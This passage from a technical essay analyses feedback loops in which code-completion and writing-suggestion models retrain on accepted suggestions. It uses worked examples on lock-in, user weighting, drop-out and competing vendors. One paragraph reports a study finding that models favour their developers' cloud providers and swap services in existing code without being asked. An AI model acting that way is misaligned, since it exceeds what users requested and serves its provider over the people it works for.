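If a small seed of B dies out, the loop may still have a second end point, or it may have only one because nearly everyone prefers A. The team therefore needs seeds of several sizes, including at least one that makes B the majority. If B still declines from there, users' own preferences probably explain the current share. If B holds or grows, the product could also have settled on B.

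### Removing a push

A temporary push, such as an instruction that favours one library or a batch of extra training examples, can change what a model suggests. The push can also come from the developer of the underlying model. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reports that earlier work found models can favour particular cloud providers and replace services in existing code without being asked. Removing the push eventually undoes its effect if the loop has one end point, but the effect may last if there are two.

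Suppose A's share has settled at 11.3%, and a developer then makes the editor suggest A in a random 20% of cases, whatever the model prefers. With k = 0.8 and retraining as before, the share rises to 44.7% after four rounds and 59.7% after six. If the developer removes the push after four rounds, the share falls back to 11.3%. If the developer removes it after six, the share keeps rising to 88.7%. A push in 10% of cases would raise the share to only about 26%, however long it lasted. This fits Arthur's point about taxes and subsidies, that a moderate incentive has little lasting effect but a slightly larger one can change the outcome permanently.

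The test can give a false alarm for two reasons. First, code from the period of the push stays in the files that the model reads, so the team should measure the convention in new projects. Second, the share may return slowly. In the same example with k = 0.4, where 50% is the only end point, each round can leave almost 80% of a small deviation in place, so half of the effect could remain after three rounds. With three major updates a year, a temporary change could look permanent for a full year. The direction in which the share moves is therefore a better guide than its level. If the share keeps drifting back in new projects, the effect is probably temporary. If it stays where it is or moves further away, the push has probably moved the loop to a different end point.

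## Finding out whose behaviour sets the end point

The examples so far have treated users as one population with a single response to each model. Real users differ in how often they accept suggestions and in how much the suggestions change what they write. A retrained model learns an average over all of them, and the developer's choice of training data determines how much weight each user gets. That choice can change the end point or determine whether retraining reaches one at all.

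### How acceptances weight people

Suppose every user sees 100 suggestions, and a fifth of users accept 60 each while the rest accept 15 each. (This example and the calculations that build on it are hypothetical.) Out of every 100 users, the 20 frequent accepters supply 1,200 accepted suggestions, and so do the other 80. One fifth of users therefore supply half of the accepted examples.

Suppose the model learns only the average length of the comments it suggests, and each retraining sets this to the average length of the comments users accepted. When the model's average is *x* words, the comments that frequent accepters accept average 1.5*x* − 3 words, because these users favour the longer ones. The comments that other users accept average 0.3*x* + 7 words. The sensitivity ε is 1.5 for frequent accepters and 0.3 for everyone else.

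If each accepted comment counts once, the loop's sensitivity is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9. If each user counts once, it is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.54. With squared-error loss, these are also the contraction factors. Reducing the distance to the end point to 1% of its initial value takes 44 retrainings at 0.9 and 8 at 0.54. At GitHub's 2025 pace, 44 retrainings would take almost fifteen years and 8 would take less than three. The loop settles at 20 words per comment if each accepted comment counts once, and at about 11 if each user counts once.

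The groups' sensitivities can be averaged because, if the weights stay fixed, the pooled data can move no further than the weighted average of the groups' movements. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) reports a check of this in simulated federated learning, where many devices train one model without pooling their raw data. Giving the devices different sensitivities had only a minor effect on accuracy and convergence when the weighted average stayed the same.

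The two-version test described earlier can therefore mislead a team that fine-tunes on accepted text. The test averages over displayed probes, so it would give 0.54 here, while the value for the training loop is 0.9. The team should estimate ε for each group and combine the estimates, weighting each group as training does.

Those weights depend on the training method. A display classifier learns from every displayed suggestion, so frequent accepters get 20% of the weight. Reinforcement learning falls in between. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, frequent accepters account for about 30% of the total, with gains and losses both counted as positive.

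### Who accepts more

The most detailed public figures on individual users come from *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, which matched survey answers from 2,047 Copilot users to four weeks of their logs. The median user accepted 293 suggestions, the average was 504, and the heaviest user accepted 5,851, as many as 20 median users. The earlier formula for effective sample size, applied to the published mean and standard deviation, gives about 785, so a model fine-tuned on these acceptances would in effect learn from about 785 equally weighted users. Some of the variation reflects time spent coding, which ranged from 1 to 364 hours. The respondents had agreed to receive emails from GitHub and accepted slightly more than other users, so the spread across all Copilot users may differ.

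Less experienced programmers seem to accept more suggestions. Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023), in *Sea Change in Software Development*, used data from about 935,000 Copilot users and found the largest benefit among the less experienced. ITPro's *GitHub*, apparently covering the same research, gives an acceptance rate of 31.9% for developers who had done little on GitHub before using Copilot and 26.2% for the most active. DX's *Copilot's impact on productivity* summarises three field experiments in which developers with longer tenure at their company were 4.3% less likely to accept suggestions. Those with shorter tenure were 9.5% more likely to adopt the tool and more likely to keep using it after the first month. These gaps are modest, but each increases the share of newer programmers' code in the log.

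Language and time of day matter less. *Productivity Assessment* reports higher acceptance in JavaScript and Python than in TypeScript. Among users in the United States, acceptance was 23.5% at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. Most of the weekend difference seems to come from who is coding, since people who rarely work at weekends accept less when they do.

One argument for giving frequent accepters more influence is that they get the most from the product, and there is some evidence for this. GitHub's *Research* (2022) grouped users by how useful they said Copilot was and found much higher acceptance among those who reported the biggest gains. But *Productivity Assessment* reports a correlation of only 0.24 between acceptance rate and self-reported productivity, so acceptance accounts for about 6% of the variation. Weighting by acceptances therefore gives a good deal of influence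 to people who accept often for other reasons.

### Who changes more

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) compared the writing of 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, and randomly gave some of each group inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English, one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and one requesting leave from work.

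Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average piece, and Americans accepted 19%. Suggestions supplied 53% of the characters in the Indian participants' finished text and 42% in the Americans'. Together, the participants accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. This pooled rate is lower than either group's average because people who accept few suggestions type more of the piece themselves and so see more suggestions. Counting every displayed suggestion equally would therefore reduce the influence of frequent accepters in a setting like this one.

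Suggestions also moved the Indian participants' writing further. Their text became more similar to what Americans wrote unaided by 0.22 standard deviations, while the Americans' text moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time on unaided text and 83.5% on text written with suggestions. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, but the change went beyond replacing Indian foods and festivals with Western ones, since the classifier's accuracy on the leave requests alone fell from 82.9% to 60%.

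The effect sizes are more trustworthy than the reported significance levels. Agarwal and colleagues treat every pair of essays as an independent observation, although each person's essays appear in many pairs. They also report that Indians edited accepted suggestions in significantly more tasks, 63.5% against 59.4%, but they tested this on 100 random resamples of the same data. The spread of those resamples suggests that a four-point gap could easily be chance.

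Nobody retrained a model in this experiment, but its figures show how a group can have a large share of the training data and little influence on the end point. Suppose writers in group *g* take the model's wording with probability *k* and otherwise follow their own habit *h*, and each new model reproduces the average of all finished text. The loop then settles at

Σ w(1 − k)h / Σ w(1 − k),

where w is each group's weight and the sums run over groups. A group's influence is proportional to w(1 − k), so people who always take the model's wording have none. If the two groups are equally large and *k* is the share of text that came from suggestions, Indian writers have 45% of the influence and Americans 55%. A phrase that all Indian writers and no Americans would use unaided would settle at 45%.

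Training only on accepted text hides this problem. Indian writers would supply about 56% of the accepted characters, but those characters are the model's wording, so the share overstates the writers' influence. The text they typed themselves would not be in the next model's training data.

### Users who leave

People who find the suggestions useless can switch them off, and their data then disappear from the log. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with one equation per group:

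λₖ(t + 1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Here λₖ is the number of users in group *k*, Rₖ is the group's average loss, and bₖ is the number of newcomers per round. The share of users who stay, ν, falls as the loss rises.

In one of their examples, two equally large groups want a model's single setting at −1 and +1. With squared error, retraining sets it to 0, which gives both groups a loss of 1. If a share e^(−R) of each group stays, each keeps 37% of its users per round, and newcomers replace the rest. This balance is an unstable fixed point. If one group grows slightly larger, the setting moves towards that group's preference, the group's loss falls and more of its users stay. Near the balance, each round enlarges the lead by about 10%, and the loop ends with a model that suits only one group.

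The average loss on the log falls throughout, so a team that watches only that loss would see steady improvement. Drop-out has a similar effect, making acceptance appear to rise.

A loop that would otherwise settle can also become unstable when users leave. In the comment example, suppose half of the users who seldom accept stop using the tool. Frequent accepters then supply two thirds of the accepted comments, and the contraction factor rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so the comments grow longer with every retraining. If retraining instead gives each user equal weight, the factor rises from 0.54 to 0.7, and the loop still settles.

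Hashimoto and colleagues tested the idea on simple autocomplete models that predict the next word from the previous one. They trained the models on different mixes of tweets from two estimated groups, written in what they call African-American English and Standard-American English. Then 1,000 online workers each copied out ten tweets from one of the groups with a model's help, rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers measured how the answers depended on the training mix and used the results to simulate the rounds of retraining. They did not observe anyone leaving a product, and the workers copied tweets instead of writing their own, so the experiment supports the link between poor suggestions and dissatisfaction better than it supports the predicted decline.

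Evidence from real products is scarce. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) found no published retention figures for any code completion system. A developer could check this channel with little effort by comparing the losses of users who left with those of similar users who stayed.

### A simulated loop with a language model

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, studied what happens when a language model trains on its own output while one group of users shrinks. In a self-consuming performative loop, the model's responses to users' prompts become its next training data, and the mix of prompts depends on which users it has served well.

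No users took part. The researchers reduced the disadvantaged group's share of the prompts on a fixed schedule, for example from 40% to 22% over three rounds, whatever the model did. They ran three tasks: continuing left- and right-leaning news articles, choosing between creative and factual styles, and solving easy and hard maths problems. Right-leaning articles, factual answers and easy problems represented the favoured group.

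Repeatedly fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B, an open model, on its own news articles raised the share of right-leaning continuations from 56% to 71%. With human-written articles in the same changing mix, the share rose only to 60%, so most of the drift came from training on the model's own output. The shrinking group may have added little. In another test with the older Llama2-7B, the share reached 74.0% with the shrinking group and 74.6% when the mix stayed constant but the prompts were new each round.

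In the maths task, the gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but the model's overall accuracy fell. A team that tracked only the gap would have seen an apparent improvement and missed the decline.

The training method also mattered. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses, slightly reduced the right-leaning share, from 63% to 61%, and made the text more coherent. The researchers had chosen the better response by quality alone. In autocomplete, users would make that choice, and they may favour the majority's style.

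### Changing who counts

The comment example shows what different remedies do to the loop. The cap in the table limits each user to 30 accepted comments.

| Training rule | Weight of frequent accepters | Contraction factor | End point | Retrainings to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance counts once | 50% | 0.90 | 20 words | 44 |
| At most 30 acceptances per user | 33% | 0.70 | 12.2 words | 13 |
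| Every user counts once | 20% | 0.54 | 10.9 words | 8 |
| Separate model for frequent accepters | 100% | 1.50 | none | never |
| Separate model for other users | 0% | 0.30 | 10 words | 4 |
| Lowest loss for the worse-served group | 50% | 0.90 | 20 words | 44 |

Giving every user the same total weight is the closest to one person, one vote, but it makes training noisy. If a user accepted only two suggestions, each would count almost 3,000 times as much as one accepted by the heaviest user in *Productivity Assessment*. An account that accepts everything unread would also get full weight. Some performative methods for federated learning guard against bad data. For example, the algorithm in *ProFL* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) aims for the performatively optimal model while limiting the effect of noisy or contaminated local data.

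A cap on each user's influence is easier to run. Influence still grows with use up to the cap, so people who barely use the product can't dominate training with a handful of examples. Accepting more suggestions beyond that adds nothing. Choosing the level means judging how much a heavy user's needs should outweigh a light user's, and a team can use the table to see how each level affects stability.

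Separate models let each group set its own end point. If each of Agarwal and colleagues' two groups had its own loop, and the model learned the average of that group's finished text, then by the formula above each loop would settle at the group's own habits. But separation also removes the damping that one group provides for another. In the comment example, the pooled loop was stable only because it included other users. The frequent accepters' own model goes from 12 words to 15, 19.5 and 26.3, and never settles. Separate models also need enough data for each group and a way to tell which group a user belongs to.

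Equalising a measure between groups in each round does not guarantee balance in later rounds. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) notes that such a decision is optimal only for a single step, because people stay or leave in response to it.

Minimising the loss of the worst-served group keeps larger groups from outweighing small ones. In Hashimoto and colleagues' example with two groups at −1 and +1, it keeps the setting at 0 however unequal the groups become, which removes the instability. It does not help in the comment example. If comment lengths vary equally within both groups, the best setting for the worse-served group is halfway between the groups' averages, which gives the frequent accepters half of the influence, as weighting by acceptances does. This objective makes a loop more stable when the small group responds weakly, but less stable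 when that group responds strongly.

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to, so Hashimoto and colleagues use distributionally robust optimisation, which needs only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. It ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. In their autocomplete test, some workers copied tweets in African-American English. The method raised these workers' median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85, while the other group lost only a little. However, the method can't distinguish a neglected dialect from noise, because both have a high loss. In a code log, it would put extra weight on random identifiers and pasted data.

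A team can also protect groups when it chooses between finished models. *Productivity Assessment* recommends splitting the results by programming language, natural language, editor and location, and not releasing a change that raises the overall figure but harms one of these slices. This rule can block a harmless change because one slice looks worse by chance. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, that would happen 64% of the time, so the team needs a stricter threshold or a repeat test.

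None of these weights can help people whose data are never used in training. GitHub's 2026 policy exempts business and enterprise customers from training, so their acceptances have a weight of zero. If they receive the same model as individual subscribers, the subscribers' habits determine where the model settles for both groups.

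## Allowing for other assistants that learn from the same text

A company that supplies an assistant can choose how much weight each of its own users gets in training. It cannot do this for people who use a competitor's assistant, and their text enters the same repositories and shared documents. When several companies train on this mixture, each new model learns partly from what the other companies' models suggested.

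### Shared text and private logs

In a hypothetical team of ten programmers, four use assistant A, four use assistant B and two use neither. Each vendor has the acceptance log of its own four users and can't read the other's. All ten programmers commit code to one repository. Any vendor with access to the repository can train on all of it, but the files don't usually show which lines a model wrote.

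The private logs also affect one another through shared files, just as the two groups in a two-version test affect each other. B can therefore influence A even if vendor A trains only on its own log. Influence through repositories is probably slower, because someone has to collect the text before training on it, but it also connects vendors whose users never work together.

### Stable equilibria and Nash equilibria

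*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) treats this situation as a game. Vendor i chooses a model θᵢ, and its data come from a distribution Dᵢ(θ₁, …, θₙ) that depends on every vendor's model. In one example, several mapping apps recommend routes and all observe the resulting traffic, much as several vendors might train on one public repository. In another, each ride-hailing company sees only its own demand, which also depends on its competitor's prices because riders compare them. Acceptance logs are more like the ride-hailing data. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) focuses on the case where all agents face one shared distribution and retrain simultaneously.

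A performatively stable equilibrium is a set of models, one per vendor, in which each model has the lowest loss on the data its vendor collects while all of them are in use, so retraining leaves every model unchanged. In a Nash equilibrium, no vendor could lower its performative risk by switching to a different model while the others kept theirs. Performative risk includes the effect of the switch on the vendor's own data, which retraining ignores.

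As with a single vendor, the model part of each vendor's gradient is zero at a stable equilibrium, while at a Nash equilibrium the model part and the data part sum to zero.

Suppose two vendors, A and B, each train an acceptance predictor, and users accept A's suggestions with probability 0.21 + 0.2θ_A + 0.1θ_B, where θ_A and θ_B are the vendors' predictions. The formula for B is the same with A and B swapped. (All numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) At the stable equilibrium, both vendors predict 30%, which is the actual acceptance rate. At the Nash equilibrium, both predict 22% while users accept 27.6%, because each vendor steers acceptance away from 50%, as the optimal model did in the single-vendor example. The average loss is 0.210 at the stable equilibrium and 0.203 at the Nash equilibrium. If the vendors chose jointly, they would both predict 15%, for a loss of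 0.201, since lowering one vendor's prediction also reduces the other's loss.

Narang and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a unique stable equilibrium if

√(Σᵢ (εᵢβᵢ/γᵢ)²) < 1.

Here εᵢ limits how far vendor i's data can move per unit of combined change in all the vendors' models, and βᵢ and γᵢ are the smoothness and curvature of its loss. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that with one vendor, the condition reduces to the earlier one that ρ be below 1. The vendors don't have to cooperate or see each other's models, provided each one's loss depends only on its own model. Stochastic gradient updates with small enough steps also approach the equilibrium.

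The conditions for finding a Nash equilibrium are much stricter. Narang and colleagues' theorem requires a combined factor below 0.5, plus a condition on how the vendors' choices change the data. In their example of competing election forecasters, that condition holds if the competitors' effects are small relative to each forecaster's own.

### Two assistants

Suppose each vendor's model learns one number, the average length of the comments it suggests. If A's average rises by one word, the comments in A's training data get 0.5 words longer (the own-effect), and those in B's training data get 0.4 words longer (the cross-effect). B's own-effect and its cross-effect on A are the same size. Retraining sets each model's average to the average in its data. Both models are stable at an average of 20 words. A starts at 24 and B at 20.

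| Retrainings | A, if B's model never changes | A and B, cross-effect 0.4 | A and B, cross-effect 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 and 20.0 | 24.0 and 20.0 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 and 21.6 | 22.0 and 22.4 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 21.6 and 21.6 | 22.4 and 22.4 |
| 5 | 20.1 | 21.2 and 21.2 | 23.2 and 23.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.7 and 20.7 | 25.2 and 25.2 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 20.2 and 20.2 | 33.5 and 33.5 |

The two models quickly become alike, and from then on each retraining multiplies their distance from 20 words by the sum of the own-effect and the cross-effect. At a cross-effect of 0.4 the sum is 0.9, so removing 99% of a shared deviation takes 44 retrainings, compared with 7 for a vendor whose competitor does not retrain. At a cross-effect of 0.6 the sum is 1.1 and comments keep getting longer, though either vendor's comment length would settle if the other stopped retraining. Vendor A's first retraining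 takes it from 24 words to 22 in every column, so vendor A could not tell from that step which case it is in.

Narang and colleagues' formula gives 0.906 and 1.105 here, very close to the exact factors, but it can also be far too cautious. If two assistants each have an own-effect of 0.8 and no influence on each other, both settle, but the formula gives 1.13. Farina and Perdomo note that the condition becomes harder to meet as players are added, and this example suggests that part of the difficulty comes from how the formula combines the vendors' effects.

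This pair can also become unstable only if each assistant influences the other. If B's comments follow A's with a cross-effect of 0.6 but A's don't follow B's, the long-run factor stays at 0.5. If a small vendor trains on text full of a large competitor's suggestions, its model will follow the competitor's, but this probably won't start a runaway loop.

More vendors can make the sum larger. If the own-effect is 0.5 and each cross-effect is 0.2, the sum is 0.7 for two vendors, 0.9 for three and 1.1 for four. This assumes each new vendor leaves the existing effects unchanged. A new vendor that only takes users from the others would weaken their effects, so the total amount of text people write with assistants may matter more than the number of vendors.

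The same applies to lock-in in the earlier example of two coding conventions. Suppose two vendors' models both favour the majority convention, and each supplies 30% of new text. With only one of them on the market, the loop would return to an even split. Together they supply 60%, which exceeds the 50% threshold, so one convention ends up with about 72% of the code.

### Chaos and mixtures of models

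Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, show that several learners can behave chaotically instead of drifting steadily in one direction. In their model, n agents predict the same outcome, and each updates its model with exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies weights instead of adding to them. If the learning rates are small enough, the agents converge to a stable point, which in this model is also optimal. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once the agents' combined influence on the outcome is large enough. Two runs with nearly identical starting points can then repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again.

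In their simulation, the stable weight on one feature is 0.7, but the weight never settles there with a learning rate of 0.05 and a combined influence of 14. By their formula, a model that starts near 0.7 would settle there if the learning rate were below about 0.032.

This result applies only partly to autocomplete. An influence of 14 means that outcomes move 14 times as far as the models do, and in the opposite direction. Users who tire of suggestions also respond in the opposite direction, but conventions that spread because models suggest them move in the same direction as the models. The chaos that Piliouras and Yu found is therefore a poor guide to lock-in, though it is a reason for vendors to update their models in smaller steps where users react against suggestions.

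Farina and Perdomo extend their mixture result to several players, however strongly the players affect one another. If every vendor uses a no-regret algorithm, the equal mixture of all past rounds is stable for all vendors at once. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if comment lengths are bounded. In the example with a cross-effect of 0.6, it would put comments at about 22.7 words after ten retrainings instead of 25.2, and at 23.3 after a hundred. Comments would still be getting longer, but more and more slowly.

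Deploying the mixture itself would be awkward because it is a mixture of rounds. The vendors would all have to draw the same past round and redeploy the models they had then, and competitors are unlikely to coordinate in this way. If each vendor drew a round independently, users would face combinations of models that had never been on the market together, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

### How much of this anyone has measured

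The results above are theory and simulation. Piliouras and Yu simulated their own equations. Narang and colleagues used records of Uber and Lyft rides in Boston, but they assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. In that simulation, total revenue was somewhat higher at the Nash equilibrium than at the stable one. None of these papers measures a cross-effect between real competing products, let alone coding assistants. The values of 0.4 and 0.6 are therefore not empirical estimates, and the true cross-effect could be close to zero.

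### What one vendor can detect

The two-version test described earlier can't detect this problem. Vendor A gives its two versions to different teams, but B offers the same model to both groups, so the comparison misses how A's suggestions affect B's model and, through it, A's own. The test gives 0.5 whether the cross-effect is 0.4 or 0.6.

Successive retrainings do include that path. In the example, the ratio of each change to the previous one approaches 0.9 or 1.1. If B retrains so often that it has fully adjusted before each of A's releases, the ratio is 0.82 or 1.22. A vendor whose test gives 0.5 while its retraining history gives 0.9 has reason to suspect feedback from outside its own product. It should first rule out the other causes discussed earlier, which are influence between its own users and changes in the outside world.

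Freezing A gives more direct evidence of B's influence. Suppose A stays at 20 words while B starts at 24 and settles toward 20. With a cross-effect of 0.4, the average in A's training data is 21.6 words, then 20.8, then 20.4. New libraries and fashions could cause similar drift, so the vendor should check whether the drift follows B's releases and whether it is larger in teams where colleagues use B. Freezing A for only some teams isn't enough to isolate B's effect, because B also learns from text that A's other users wrote with newer versions of A, so some of the drift would come from A itself, through B.

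Vendor A could also run an experiment without B's cooperation, by buying subscriptions to B for a random half of a group of teams and comparing the logs and the results from A's frozen probes between the two halves. This would measure the effect of having access to B. The cross-effect in the theory is the effect of a change in B's model, and estimating it would require two versions of B. Narang and colleagues' adaptive algorithm estimates such effects by having players deploy slightly perturbed models and compare the resulting data, but it assumes that players can see each other's parameters, which competing vendors often keep secret.

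### What one vendor can do

An editor can record whether each piece of text came from its own model, from the user's typing or from somewhere else. Vendor A can then leave its own suggestions out of training. The remaining text still mixes what people wrote themselves with what B suggested, unless B labels its output in a form A can read. Labels that survive in the repository would mostly help competitors filter their training data, so no vendor has a strong reason to add them first. Labels also become unreliable once a user edits a suggestion.

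Another option is to train partly on text from people who use no assistant. Lee and Zrnic's result on outside data, described earlier, suggests how much this helps. The table applies both remedies to the example with a cross-effect of 0.6.

| What the vendors do | Joint contraction factor |
|---|---|
| Both retrain as before | 1.10 |
| A stops retraining | 0.50 |
| A removes its own model's influence from its data | 0.90 |
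| A takes 30% of its data from people who use no assistant | 0.93 |
| Both take 30% from people who use no assistant | 0.77 |

In this example, vendor A can stabilize both products by itself if it reduces its own-effect from 0.5 to below 0.28, which would bring the joint factor under 1. Filtering out its own suggestions will not remove all of A's influence, because users also pick up habits from suggestions and then type the text themselves.

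People who use no assistant aren't fully independent either, because they read and edit files that contain model output. They may also be an unusual group, such as employees of firms that ban these tools, and a model that relies too heavily on their data may suit its actual users less well.

### Users who switch assistants

The analysis so far assumes that each vendor keeps the same users, but people can switch assistants or use two at once. A programmer who starts using A after a year with B brings habits from B into A's log on the first day, even if the two products have no files in common.

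Switching can also make the cross-effect negative. Suppose A starts to show more suggestions and some users who dislike interruptions move to B. B's log then contains more rejections, so B learns to show fewer suggestions, which attracts more such users. A keeps the users who accept readily and learns to show still more. If both cross-effects are −0.6, the joint factor is again 1.1, but the gap between the products grows while their average settles. This need not be bad for users, since some want few suggestions and others want many. But it would make each vendor's log a worse guide to how the other's users would respond.

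Vendor A can look for B's influence by asking new users which assistant they used before. If people who come from B accept frozen probes at a different rate in their first week than people who have never used an assistant, either B changed their habits or they were different to begin with. A large change in the number of people arriving from B is also a reason to re-estimate the contraction factor, because it changes how much each group of users counts in A's training data.

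## Judging whether the stable model is a good one

A vendor that has estimated its contraction factor and allowed for competitors may know which model its retraining loop will settle on, but it still has to decide whether that model is good. The model will be performatively stable but may not be performatively optimal, and neither property makes it good for users. A good model saves users time, helps them write correct code and leaves them with the text they meant to write. A model can do any one of these and fail at the other two.

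### One example with three answers

In the earlier show-rate example, the editor shows documentation comments at a share s of opportunities, and users accept them with probability 0.30 − 0.08s. (All numbers in this section's worked examples are invented.) Under Cursor's illustrative reward, the average reward per opportunity is s(0.05 − 0.08s). At the stable rate of 0.625, users accept 25% of the comments, so gains and losses cancel. The reward is highest at half that rate, 0.3125, where users accept 27.5% of the comments and the average is about 0.008 per opportunity.

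Whether either rate is good for users depends on how long they spend on each comment. Suppose, as before, that a user takes 3 seconds to read a comment, 3 to edit it and 15 to write it unaided. An acceptance saves 9 seconds and a rejection wastes 3, the same ratio as in the reward, so the optimal show rate also saves users the most time. Now suppose that reading takes 5 seconds. An acceptance saves 7 seconds and a rejection wastes 5, so showing a comment saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above 42%, and these users never accept more than 30%.

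| Show rate | Reward per 1,000 opportunities | Time saved if reading takes 3 seconds | Time saved if reading takes 5 seconds | Standard met if reading takes 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0 | 0 | −1,250 seconds | Stable |
| 0.3125 | 7.8 | 94 seconds | −531 seconds | Performatively optimal |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Best for users |

Neither of the lower rates is stable. At 0.3125, users accept more than the 25% at which a comment breaks even, so retraining raises the rate. At 0, they accept 30% of the small random sample that the editor still shows, so retraining raises the rate there too.

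A developer can't tell from an acceptance log which reading time is right, whether a comment describes the code correctly, or whether the user would have written something else.

Perdomo and colleagues note that the stable and optimal models are the same if users don't respond to the model at all. At the other extreme, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which outcomes on average match whatever the model predicts, so every model is stable. The same would be true of acceptance predictors if users accepted suggestions at whatever rate the model predicted.

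### How far apart the stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2Lε/γ.

As before, ε is the sensitivity of users' data and γ is the curvature of the loss. L is the most that the loss on a record can change per unit of change in the record.

To see why the bound holds, call the distance between the two models d.

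1. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data. Because the loss curves upwards, the optimal model's loss on those data is higher by at least γd²/2.
2. On the data that it produces itself, the optimal model has a loss no higher than the stable model has on its own data. The move from one set of data to the other must therefore lower the optimal model's loss by at least γd²/2.
3. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so the move can lower the loss by at most Lεd.
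4. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives the bound.

For the acceptance predictor with a stable prediction of 0.30, L is 1, because changing a response from 0 to 1 changes the squared error by at most 1. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 2, the bound is 0.2, so the optimal prediction lies between 0.10 and 0.50. The optimal prediction is actually 0.233, so the bound is loose, but it excludes most possible predictions.

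The bound doesn't help in the show-rate example. With the penalty of 0.05s², L is 1, ε is 0.08 and γ is 0.1, so the bound is 1.6, although show rates only run from 0 to 1. The real gap is less than 0.09. Without the penalty, γ is zero and the theorem gives no bound. The theorem also doesn't cover a language model's weights.

Miller and colleagues construct a case in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any available model. In an autocomplete version, θ measures how far a model leans towards terse comments (−1) or detailed ones (+1), and users' own writing shifts to z = 0.8θ. The loss is −θz + θ²/2, which rewards agreement with users and penalises leaning. Each retraining multiplies the lean by 0.8, so the loop settles at a neutral model with a loss of 0. If the developer kept the model at either extreme, users' writing would shift towards it and the loss would be −0.3.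 A team that checked only whether ρ was below 1 would approve this loop, and the bound, again 1.6, would not reveal the problem. Users might still prefer the neutral model, since the lower loss comes from moving their writing towards an extreme.

Miller and colleagues also show when this can't happen. If ρ is at most 0.5, half the limit for retraining, and a condition called mixture dominance holds, the performative risk is convex, so a developer who keeps making small improvements will approach the optimum. Mixture dominance means that the data from a model partway between two others never give a higher average loss than a matching mixture of the data from those two. A yes-or-no outcome meets this condition under any loss if its probability changes linearly with the parameters, as it does in the acceptance predictor.

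When ρ is between 0.5 and 1, the loop settles, but it may settle far from the optimum. Suppose users accept with probability 0.12 + 0.6θ. Retraining then settles at a prediction of 0.30, with a loss of 0.21. The loss is lowest, at 0.12, if the developer predicts that nobody will accept, because the editor then displays suggestions so discreetly that only 12% of users accept them, and the prediction is nearly right.

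### Why retraining overshoots

At a show rate of 0.3125, each comment shown yields an average reward of 0.025. Showing comments at one more opportunity in every hundred therefore raises the average reward per opportunity by 0.00025. But it also tires users a little, which lowers acceptance by 0.08 percentage points on the 31% of opportunities where the editor already shows a comment. This lowers the average reward per opportunity by 0.00025, so the gain and the loss cancel. The log contains only the gain, so gradient steps on it keep raising the show rate until it reaches 0.625, where showing a comment yields no reward on average.

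Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, find the same factor of two for any loss that multiplies the parameter by an outcome whose average changes linearly with the parameter. They also simulate a seller of five goods, each of which sells less as its price rises. Full retraining treats demand as fixed and sets every price to the maximum allowed, while gradient steps settle at prices that earn less than the best ones.

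The general formula follows from the product rule. The performative risk is a sum over possible records,

PR(θ) = Σ P_θ(z) ℓ(z; θ),

and differentiating each factor in turn gives

∇PR(θ) = Σ P_θ(z) ∇ℓ(z; θ) + Σ ℓ(z; θ) ∇P_θ(z).

Since ∇P_θ equals P_θ times ∇log P_θ, both terms are averages over the data that the current model produces:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log P_θ(z)].

Of the two parts described earlier, retraining uses only the model part. The data part weights each record's loss by how quickly that record becomes more common as the model changes, a rate that a log from one model doesn't show.

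In the show-rate example, using reward instead of loss, the term that retraining uses is 0.05 − 0.08s and the omitted term is −0.08s.

| Show rate | Term that retraining uses | Omitted term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.3125 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0 |
| 0.625 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

A penalty of 0.04s² on the reward adds the omitted gradient term, −0.08s, so small gradient steps would settle at the optimum. The earlier penalty of 0.05s², added only to make full retraining settle, happens to produce a rate that earns 0.0077 per opportunity, almost the maximum of 0.0078. But a team can't choose the right penalty without learning from users that acceptance falls by 0.08 per unit of show rate. Even with the exact penalty, full retraining has a ρ of 1 and alternates between two rates.

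### Estimating the omitted term

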